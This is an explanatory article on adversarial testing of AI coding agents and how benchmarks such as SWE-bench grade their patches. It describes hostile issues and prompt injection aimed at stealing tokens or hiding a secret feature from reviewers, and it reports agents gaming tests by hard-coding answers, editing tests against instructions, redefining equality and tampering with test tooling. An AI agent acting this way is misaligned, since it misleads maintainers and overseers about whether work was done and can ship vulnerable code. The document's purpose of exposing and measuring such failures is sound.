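# Adversarial testing of AI systems that write code patches

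## What is being tested, and who is the adversary?

A patch-writing agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and submit changes to a program. Its usual job is to fix bugs. Someone reports a fault in plain language, and the agent looks for the cause in the project's code and submits a patch, a set of line changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Adversarial testing means deliberately searching for cases where a patch looks acceptable but leaves the bug in place, breaks something else or opens a security hole.

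The practical reason for adversarial testing is that AI systems now write so much code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work, and a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. The paper also notes that developers review a shrinking share of what the agents write. With less human review, catching faulty patches depends more on automatic tests.

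### From issue to merge

Most of the research concerns projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories. A repository holds a program's files and the history of their changes. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, which is a bug report or feature request written in ordinary prose.

Suppose a maintainer hands such an issue to an agent. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository's files. It searches for the functions mentioned in the report, opens the files around them, perhaps reproduces the crash, edits some lines and runs whatever tests it can find. If the tests fail, it edits again. It then submits its patch, usually as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project's main branch. The project's servers run the regression tests, which check that behaviour which worked before the change still works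 after it. The project may also have other merge checks, such as a program that scans for suspicious code, a second language model or a person who reads the changes, or it may have none. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack scenario on projects that merge automatically once the tests pass, or whose reviewer barely checks the changes, and cites earlier studies for both practices.

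In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned the first part of this process into a scored benchmark. They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they restored the repository to its state before the developers' fix, added the tests from the pull request, and ran them before and after applying the fix. They listed tests that failed before the fix and passed after it as FAIL_TO_PASS; these represent the bug. They listed tests that passed both times as PASS_TO_PASS; these represent behaviour that a fix must preserve. They discarded candidates that had no FAIL_TO_PASS tests or would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

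*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the human-checked subset of 500 tasks that many later studies use. The agent gets the old repository and the issue, but not the developers' own patch or the tests that came with it. To score a submission, the evaluation software resets the repository, installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the developers had touched. The task counts as "resolved" if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply even after an attempt at automatic repair.

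In the original benchmark, the median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so old behaviour usually has some protection. But 60% of tasks have only one FAIL_TO_PASS test to check whether a patch fixes the issue.

Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Models passed that score long ago, but researchers still use the format. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later benchmarks based on it for Java and other languages, for issues that contain images, and for longer tasks. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still applies the official rule that a patch is unsuccessful if it fails even one test.

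The system being tested is always a model inside a particular scaffold. One widely used scaffold, SWE-agent, shows the model a file 100 lines at a time and gives it custom search and editing commands. According to Brand and Denain, a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and the same model family can do much worse with tools it was not trained to call. A successful attack on one pairing of model and scaffold is therefore primarily evidence about that pairing, and applying the result to the model in general requires further argument.

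### Three patches that pass

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A small web service has a function that takes a file name from a request and returns that file from a folder of reports. The function crashes when the name contains a space. A user files an issue that gives "March summary.pdf" as an example. The project has a test that requests this exact file and currently fails, along with older tests that request a file with an ordinary name and a file that does not exist. The agent can open and run all of these tests.

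Patch A decodes the space properly and leaves the rest of the function alone, including a check that blocks requests for files outside the reports folder. Patch B also handles the space, but it rewrites the lines that build the file path and drops that check. With this patch, anyone who can reach the service can read other files on the machine. Security engineers call this weakness path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness. Patch C adds a line that returns the expected contents only for the name "March summary.pdf", so every other name with a space still causes a crash.

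| Request | In the tests? | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "March summary.pdf" | yes | served | served | served |
| Ordinary name | yes | served | served | served |
| File that does not exist | yes | error message | error message | error message |
| "April summary.pdf" | no | served | served | crash |
| File outside the folder | no | refused | **served** | refused |

All three patches pass the visible tests. Patch C would be harder to write if the benchmark withheld the new test, but still not very hard, because a developer writing a test for a bug may well take the file name from the bug report.

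### Average success and worst cases

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, give the set-up a compact notation. Let R be the repository, i the issue and V the agent. The agent produces a patch

p = V(R, i),

and the test procedure returns a verdict T(R, p), which is 1 if the patch applies cleanly and passes both lists of tests and 0 otherwise. For the report server, T is 1 for patches A, B and C alike. One simplification hides in the equals sign: language models are random to a degree, so the same R and i can yield patch A on Monday and patch B on Tuesday. Sun and colleagues write the output as a draw from a distribution for this reason and sample several solutions per task.

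Ordinary evaluation takes a fixed collection of N tasks and reports the average verdict,

(1/N) · Σ T(Rₖ, V(Rₖ, iₖ)),

which is the share of tasks resolved. Nobody picks the tasks to make the agent fail, and the number is a fair estimate of how the agent does on more tasks of the same sort.

In adversarial evaluation, the tester searches for inputs instead of using the collection as given. Let B(R, p) = 1 if the patch has some bad property that the tester cares about, such as a planted vulnerability. The tester looks for an altered issue i′ or repository R′ for which the agent's patch has both T = 1 and B = 1. In ordinary evaluation, T = 1 means the agent succeeded, but an attacker needs T = 1 because a harmful patch that fails the tests will normally go no further.

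Chen and colleagues write the search as a constrained optimisation. The goal is to find the issue text that brings the patched program's behaviour on a secret trigger input closest to what the attacker wants, while the program still gives the right output for every input in the project's tests. They cannot solve this directly because nobody knows the trigger input until the agent has written its patch, and there is no gradient to follow from the words of an issue to the behaviour of a program. Instead, they use a target that needs no execution during the search, which is whether the patch contains the planted function and some other part of the code calls it.

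The two kinds of evaluation measure different things, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. An agent that resolves nine out of ten tasks may still write a vulnerable patch for every well-made hostile issue. A single successful attack shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it. An adversarial success rate also depends on how hard the tester searched and what the attacker was assumed to be able to do.

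### Four sources of failure

**A hostile issue author** can only write text in the project's issue tracker. They want the agent to produce a patch like B, which repairs the reported bug and passes the tests but contains a vulnerability they can use later. In the threat model of Trad and colleagues, the issue author may read a public repository, its documentation and its old issues, but does not know which agent the project runs and cannot change the code, the tests or the patch. The typical hostile issue keeps a genuine bug report and adds a requirement that sounds like maintenance. Someone else has to start the agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that starts only when a repository owner puts a special tag on the issue, so an owner acting in good faith triggers the attack.

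The best count so far of such people covers a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an agent reads so that it serves them instead of its user. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site does not display to human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, and 39 were in issues. Most of these attackers wanted something other than a bad patch. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or access tokens from the agent's environment, and 16 tried to use the agent for side jobs such as promoting the attacker's own projects. One case closely fits the pattern of the hostile issue. The owner of a small game bot had an agent implement feature requests from players,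 and one requester asked for a new command that would secretly award them points and told the agent to hide the award from reviewers.

The census provides reassuring evidence about hidden text but almost none about other attacks, because it would not have detected a hostile issue written as a plausible, fully visible request. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the undisplayed comments stopped the attacks entirely, but no such filter exists for a visible sentence that asks for a bad design.

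**Hostile or flawed material in the repository** reaches the agent through R instead of i. It can be placed in files of standing instructions for coding assistants, comments in source code, project documentation and the manifests that list a program's dependencies (*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, 2026). The attacker in *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can change any file, through a malicious pull request or a contributor's stolen account. This attacker has far more access than an issue author, but has to prepare the files without knowing what the user will ask the agent to do or what machine it will run on. The goal is also different. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent, while working, runs a script that sends a planted secret to an outside server. The final patch may be flawless, so examining only the patch would miss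 the harm.

Flawed material does not have to come from an attacker. The report server may contain an older function that serves images without checking the folder, and an agent that copies its style will write patch B. Sun and colleagues study this accidental case and exclude deliberate planting. They give the agent the same task in versions of a repository that differ only in whether similar code elsewhere is secure, so any difference in the new code's security comes from the surrounding code. They note that an attacker who planted insecure examples would exploit the same mechanism.

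**An agent that tries to pass the tests instead of fixing the problem** writes patch C. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The adversary here is the agent itself, and it has much better access than any outsider. It can read the repository, run the visible tests as often as the scaffold allows and edit nearly everything, but on a benchmark in the SWE-bench format it can't see the tests that decide whether its patch passes. The agent need not have anything like an intention to cheat. If training or selection has favoured outputs that pass tests, we should expect outputs that pass tests, including some that do nothing else. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility as a structural weakness of test-based evaluation, but their experiments concern hostile issues and so don't show how often reward hacking happens.

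In the remaining case, probably the most common in daily use, there is **no attacker at all**. Neither the issue nor the repository is malicious, and the agent introduces a fault by mistake while trying to fix the bug. It may drop the folder check simply because the shorter version of the function looked cleaner. Brand and Denain mention that patches which pass a benchmark's tests can introduce bugs that the tests do not cover. Here the tester does the searching, looking for an input on which the patched program does the wrong thing. The tester has full access, including the developers' patch and the withheld tests, and can write new tests.

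*TestJack* (2026), an auditing procedure for coding benchmarks, sets a useful standard of proof for both reward hacking and ordinary defects. An auditor who suspects a patch must write an executable test that demonstrates the problem on the patched code. The auditor must also check that test against an independent oracle, which is another way of deciding what the correct behavior is, preferably a trusted version of the program that passes the test. An auditor who can't demonstrate the problem records the suspicion only as a note. The test for patch C would request "April summary.pdf", and the test for patch B would request a file outside the folder and check that the request is refused.

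Such a test can show that a patch is flawed, but not what caused the flaw. Patch B could result from a hostile issue that asked for simpler path handling, a careless image function nearby in the code, or the agent's own mistake, and its lines might be identical in all three cases. To attribute the flaw to an attack, the tester also needs to run the same agent on the same task without the attack. Because the agent's output varies randomly, the tester has to repeat the runs with and without the attack and compare how often the flaw appears.

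### Black-box access and query budget

Nearly every study of these attacks describes its adversary as black-box. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* gives the usual definition, which is that the attacker cannot directly observe the model's internal state or its prompts. Such an attacker can still see a good deal of an open-source project from outside, because the code is public and the workflow files that tell the agent what to do often are too. Nine of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in those workflow files, so these attackers had read the files first.

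The definition also leaves open whether the attacker may practise. A query budget is the number of times an attacker can submit an input to the target and see the result before the attempt that counts. Two papers that both use the term "black-box" set different budgets. Chen and colleagues allow up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent writes a patch for the current version of the issue, a checking program reports where the planted code appears and whether anything calls it, and a second language model uses that report to rewrite the issue. Trad and colleagues allow no practice on the target. They develop each issue against a stand-in agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and keep the issue once the stand-in has inserted the planted code and connected it to the repair. They then try the finished text on agents that run on other models.

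The number of tries an attacker gets can change the success rate enough to make comparisons misleading. If a hypothetical attack works one time in ten and tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real tries are not independent. Attackers use what each try reveals to rewrite the next, which improves their chances, but some tasks may resist every attempt, which reduces them. More tries still help the attacker overall, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the query budget.

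The number of times a tester runs an attack is separate from the attacker's budget. Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiment 1,920 times, across 20 repositories, four types of task, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of instructions for the agent and two ways of placing the hostile script. They used these runs to measure how a fixed attack performs as circumstances change, not to improve the attack, and the attacker they model gets no feedback.

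How many attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on where they practice. On a live project, every failed attempt leaves a strange issue in a public tracker under somebody's account, and ten in a row would probably attract notice. But an attacker who has learned from the workflow files which agent a project uses can copy the repository, run the same agent privately and rehearse until the issue works. The maintainers would then see only the final version, and computing costs would limit the number of attempts.

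## What does a passing regression suite prove?

A passing test suite shows that the patched program gave the expected results for the inputs in that suite, on one machine, in one run. Rerunning the report server's tests a thousand times would not distinguish patch A from patch B, because no test requests a file outside the reports folder.

Even a longer suite can check only some of a program's possible inputs. A function that takes a file name, for example, has practically unlimited possible inputs, so some wrong programs will always pass the suite and misbehave on inputs it doesn't check. Researchers in automatic program repair therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given suite, and *correct* if it makes the program do what the project requires on every input it has to handle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review 33 studies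 with this distinction in mind and warn that labels such as "resolved" often blur it. In the SWE-bench format, a "resolved" patch is plausible but may not be correct.

Coverage, which developers often use to judge a suite, is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. It can be badly misleading because deleting an untested security check raises it. Patch A keeps the line that refuses outside requests, but no test reaches that line. The agent deleted it in patch B, so the tests run all the remaining lines and coverage is higher, even though patch B is the dangerous one.

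### What repair researchers found in 2015

The repair tools of that period made large numbers of small edits to a faulty program and kept a version that passed the tests. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard reran the patches that several of these tools had produced. Wu and colleagues recount that some of the patches did not really pass, because the test software checked only a weak stand-in for the right output. One set-up used the patched PHP interpreter to help judge its own tests. Other patches did pass but still broke the program. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) report in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting the faulty feature. Such a deletion can pass a test that checks only whether a crash has gone away.

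In the same year, Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun studied automated repair of small programs, using one set of tests to guide the repair and an independently written set to grade it. Patches that passed the guiding tests could fail the grading tests, a problem called overfitting. Better guiding tests led to patches that did better on the grading tests. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted.

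SWE-bench also withholds the deciding tests from the agent, but an agent can still overfit to tests it writes for itself. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which a repair system checked its patches against model-written tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed those tests failed the withheld ones (21.8%). With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33.0%). When the system then revised its patches against the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the share of those that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%, respectively. Ordinary revision against an incomplete test can cause this overfitting without any deliberate gaming.

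### Tests that never ran, and results misread

Running all of a project's existing tests can expose faulty patches before anyone writes new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues collected 877 patches that had passed those tests on SWE-bench Verified, produced by three systems (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands), and ran each project's entire suite on them. Excluding tests of coding style, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own fix passes. Counting these patches as failures lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoding function could not handle. Django already had a test that exposed the problem, but the benchmark did not run it.

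The benchmark can also misread a test that does run, because it gets its results by searching the printed log for text patterns. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a Django test whose log entry takes up two lines, and the software had recorded "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After they repaired the log reader, the lists of required tests changed for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 79 patches that had counted as passing failed.

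Both faults are easy to fix, and neither is evidence of how hard it is to judge patches. The methods below are for the harder case, in which every existing test runs properly and the patch is still wrong.

### Generating extra tests

UTBoost uses GPT-4o, a language model, to write additional tests. The model reads the issue and the original tests, picks the files and then the functions and lines where new tests belong, and writes the tests there. UTBoost then runs each new test on two versions of the program, one with the developers' reference fix and one with the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers inspect the case and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

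One example comes from the plotting library seaborn. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two lists of data, x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The original test has missing values in both lists and never triggers this error, but a new test with a missing value only in x exposes the fault.

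The method found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks' tests were wrong. Most tasks were unchanged, which could mean their tests were good or GPT-4o was not very good at attacking them. Later results strongly suggest that GPT-4o was the limitation.

### Comparing the patch with the reference fix

UTBoost already compares two programs, but its test writer does not target any particular patch. *Differential testing* searches for an input on which two programs behave differently. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool for this, and ran it on their 877 patches.

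1. It runs the developers' tests on both versions and records which functions call which. From these records it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
2. For each function, it gives a small language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how an existing test reaches the change. The model has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
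3. If an attempt does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets two rounds to repair them.
4. It discards tests that stray from the chosen function and tests whose results are unstable.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The full developer test suite had missed 215 of them, so the two checks mostly catch different patches.

But a difference in behavior is not necessarily an error. Suppose the maintainers' fix for the report server also removes a stray space from the end of a file name, and patch A does not. If a user requests "April summary.pdf" with a trailing space, the maintainers' version returns the file and patch A returns an error message. Both fixes are valid because the issue never mentioned trailing spaces, so a differential test would raise a false alarm.

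To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four certainly correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One undecided patch was for a crash in the plotting library matplotlib when saving a figure to a file. The agent's patch drops the figure's link to its display on saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the developers' fix keeps the link usable. The issue does not specify which behavior users should get.

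Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. One example, from the algebra library sympy, is a lot like patch B. When a certain setting was off, sympy wrongly rejected some ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch stopped these rejections by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so sympy then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

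From these counts, the paper estimates that 11.0% of all plausible patches are wrong, which would inflate the three systems' scores by about six points. The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are typical of the 260, and it counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the estimate would rise to about 31%. The share of wrong patches could therefore be anywhere from roughly 11% to 31%, and more testing would not narrow this range much, because there is no statement of what the program should do. An earlier manual check, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% of 251 patches from the SWE-agent scaffold with GPT-4 passed despite being wrong. That is near the lower end of the range, though it concerns an older system.

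Adding more human judges does not settle whether a patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 automatically generated patches, with five independent verdicts on each. All five verdicts matched for 118 patches, about 62%.

### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* turns the question round and tests the suite instead of the patch. The tester makes small faulty copies of a correct program, called mutants, and runs the suite on each. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The usual measure is

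killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one whose edit makes no difference to what the program does, so that no test could or should kill it. Traditional tools create mutants mechanically, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. For the report server, a useful mutant would be patch A without its folder check. It survives all three tests, which tells the maintainers exactly which test they are missing.

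*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with UTBoost, has a language model write mutants of this more realistic kind and combines this with a search for gaps in coverage. GPT-5 first writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It then looks for tests that require incidental details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Next, an analysis of the reference fix marks the nearby lines that influence the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any marked lines that no test has run yet. If the maintainers' fix looked like patch A, this step would find the refusal line in the folder check.

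The model then writes mutants, which are variants of the reference fix that are meant to be faulty but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the fix. If a non-equivalent mutant passes the improved suite, the suite has a gap, so the model writes a test to reject that mutant. If an equivalent mutant fails, some test is too strict, and the model loosens that test.

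The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 top submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 systems changed rank. The average score fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages, so hard tasks do not necessarily have good tests.

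Planting faults contributed less than the paper's framing suggests. The initial generated tests alone lowered scores by an average of 10.34 points. Adding the coverage step brought this to 11.30, and adding the planted faults brought it to 14.56. On the same patches, the UTBoost tests lowered scores by only 0.70 points. So most of the gain over UTBoost came from generating tests again with a newer model that could also see the reference fix.

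Seeing the reference fix can lead to tests that reject correct patches. The researchers reviewed all 500 tasks and found that, despite the loosening steps, the new tests for 53 of them still required something peculiar to the reference fix. They corrected those tests by hand before reporting the main results. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is a share of tasks and, as Wu and colleagues point out, does not measure the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is still about 15% of the total.

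I would treat the 19.78% as a high estimate of how many passing patches are wrong, because of cases like the paper's leading example. The issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. Twenty-five patches fail a new test in which the password is a number. A careful developer would probably convert the number to text. But the issue, as summarised in the paper, does not mention anyone using a number as a password, so a reviewer could reasonably call the patches correct.

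### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures such as crashes and illegal uses of memory. It needs no list of right answers, because these failures are bad whatever the program is supposed to do. A fuzzer that sent random file names to the report server would soon find patch C's fault, since patch C crashes on nearly every name with a space. It could miss patch B's fault however long it ran, because patch B serves the wrong file without crashing. To catch that fault, someone would have to give the fuzzer a rule to check, such as "every file served lies inside the reports folder".

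The evidence on patches comes mostly from older repair tools. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, which checks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as overfitting. Rejecting bad patches does not produce good ones, and building Opad into a repair tool led to only one more correctly repaired bug. Opad also flagged a valid patch because the repaired program reached an existing, unrelated bug.

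Random inputs can catch more bad patches if the reference fix supplies the expected outputs. In a study of 638 patches for Java programs, tests built this way exposed 274 of the 381 patches labeled overfitting. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labeled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those 16 were mislabeled and the other six were false alarms.

Automatic input generation is harder to apply to the large Python projects in SWE-bench, where a test may need a working database before it can call the project's code. Wang and colleagues tried Pynguin, a generator that searches for inputs without a language model, on 133 patches. It failed to produce tests for all but three of them, often because it crashed. None of the tests it did produce showed a difference in behavior between a patch and its reference fix, while PatchDiff found such differences for 56 patches.

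### Flaky tests

All these methods assume that a test gives the same result each time it runs on the same code. A *flaky* test can give different results, for example because it depends on the clock, a network connection or the order in which other tests run. If each of the 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests in a median SWE-bench task failed at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch would fail the task about 5% of the time.

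Flaky tests are especially troublesome in differential testing, because a test that happens to pass on one version and fail on the other looks the same as one that reveals a real difference in behavior. PatchDiff therefore runs each such test 20 times on each version and keeps it if it passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least once on the other.

This rule removes very unstable tests but is weaker against mildly unstable ones. Suppose a test fails at random with probability p, whichever patch is in place. Its chance of passing 20 times in a row is q = (1 − p)²⁰, and it survives the filter with probability 2q(1 − q). That is about 0.2% for a test that fails 30% of the time and 50% for one that fails once in 30 runs. The practical effect is probably small, because a test that fails so rarely would seldom show a difference between patches in the first place, and Wang and colleagues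 did not trace any of the false alarms in their sample to flakiness. Requiring 20 failures out of 20 would filter out mildly unstable tests too, but it would also miss patches that really do fail only occasionally.

### Tests that reject correct patches

A suite can also be too strict. The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, and some of those tests require details that are not in the issue. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. According to the issue, a date form should not crash when someone submits an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the task.

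In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened benchmark it had released in 2024, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that rejected working solutions. This figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark's tasks repeatedly and chose the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each one. Because tests that reject correct patches can make a model fail, choosing tasks this way overrepresents those with bad tests. Wu and colleagues make the same objection and say that a rate for the full benchmark would require a representative sample.

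If the audit is right that 59.4% of 138 tasks are flawed, then at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. This is above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 by checking 40 unsolved tasks and extrapolating.

| Who checked | Tasks examined | How they chose them | Share with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 from Verified | None of five leading systems solved them | 35% |
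| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from Verified | o3 did not solve them consistently | at least 59.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 in Verified | No selection | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public tasks in Pro | No selection | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 public tasks in Pro | No selection | 35% |

In OpenAI's July audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated pipeline judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human annotators judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI summarised this as about 30%. Unlike the February figure, this estimate covers the whole public set. It also includes tasks broken for reasons other than overly strict tests, although such tests were among the main causes.

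Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified if both models returned "no". On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, and the error rate on borderline tasks, or on sound tasks in Pro, is unknown. The share of tasks flagged also depended strongly on how the tasks were selected. The method flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that no top system solves, but only 5% of those that at least nine in ten top systems solve.

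They then checked the flags by running code. Claude loosened the suspect requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% now passed. Because any weaker test will let more patches through, they also made Claude loosen tests in tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% passed. In four of the five tasks behind most of that 29%, the patches they sampled really had missed a related case, so the 61% must include some wrong patches too. If all of the 61% were correct, the top 30 systems would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

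SWE-ABS lowered the leading systems' scores on the same benchmark by an average of 14.56 points. We cannot simply subtract one correction from the other, because each relies on a language model's reading of what an issue requires, and each is probably too large. But evidently, grading errors on some tasks can raise a system's score by several points while errors on other tasks lower it by several points.

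Anyone who strengthens a suite therefore has to measure both errors. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for tests that language models write. It pairs 619 tasks with pools of correct and incorrect patches from coding agents, and checks whether a generated suite accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one. According to Wu and colleagues, the best configuration reproduced the original bug in 59.29% of tasks but classified every patch correctly in only 9.21%. This standard is strict, because a single misclassified patch counts as failure. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from each benchmark's official tests. If an official test is too strict, a correct patch is labeled incorrect, and a generated suite that accepts it is marked wrong.

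## How do testers find out whether an agent fixed the bug or only satisfied the tests?

Patch C passes the report server's tests, but anyone who reads the code will see the name "March summary.pdf" and suspect a trick. Test-gaming, a kind of reward hacking, is often harder to spot than this, and one form of it produces a good patch.

### The forms of test-gaming

Patch C contains **answers fixed for the test's inputs**. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes more elaborate versions. One model's code tracked how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Another model's code created a value that counted as equal to any text, so every comparison with it succeeded.

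**Editing or deleting tests** is a cruder way to get a passing result. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered a faulty test in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and reversed what the test checked, despite instructions not to modify the tests. The SWE-bench format largely blocks this by restoring the developers' test files before scoring. An ordinary project lacks this protection unless a reviewer looks at changes to the tests.

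An agent can leave the tests unchanged and **alter the test tools**, the software that runs the tests or reports their results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that the SWE-bench evaluator accepts results produced inside the same container, or isolated computing environment, that holds the patched code. A patch can add a configuration file that rewrites the reported outcomes, and this file remains when the test files are restored. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar weakness in SWE-bench Pro with a scripted agent that received full marks by replacing a program the tests depend on, without editing any source code.

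An agent can copy the reference fix because benchmark tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed. If the container still holds the repository's later history, or the agent has internet access, the agent can find the developers' patch and submit it. Tests can't expose the copying, because the submitted patch may be identical to the developers' fix. A maintainer would happily merge it, but a benchmark score that includes such patches overstates how well the agent can fix new bugs, which have no existing patch to copy.

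### Tests that contradict the issue

ImpossibleBench exposes gaming by giving agents tests that an honest solution should fail. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces a single expected result with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. On the report server, where "March summary.pdf" should load according to the issue, a one-off test would require an error message for that name, while a conflicting test would require both the file and the error message.

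The researchers ran each altered test on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded it if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The researchers told them to follow the written description and, if a test contradicted it, to stop and explain. The paper defines an agent's cheating rate as the share of these tasks it passes.

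GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of one-off tasks built from short, self-contained programming problems. Models with similar rates also used different methods. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of editing tests, special-casing inputs, tracking earlier calls and redefining equality.

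Zhong and colleagues go a little too far in treating any pass on an altered task as proof of gaming. An agent may reasonably take the tests as a more exact specification than the issue. The audits of SWE-bench Verified found that many of its unaltered tests require details that the issue leaves out. In one altered Django task, the issue asked for a new option name to replace a deprecated one, but the test required the deprecated name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues concede that this could be an excuse or a misunderstanding.

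The instruction to put the description first weakens that defence, and conflicting tests weaken it further, because ordinary code can't return two different results for the same input. But in one of the paper's examples, an agent could pass both checks honestly. Together, they require an error message to contain the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to use it. A message with both names would pass, and some developers might find it more helpful.

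Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, reran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, with 100 samples each. All four gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking, the same models did so at most 2% of the time. Roth and colleagues don't say which instructions the agents received, and the wording can change the rate by tens of points, so the higher range doesn't show that gaming has increased since 2025.

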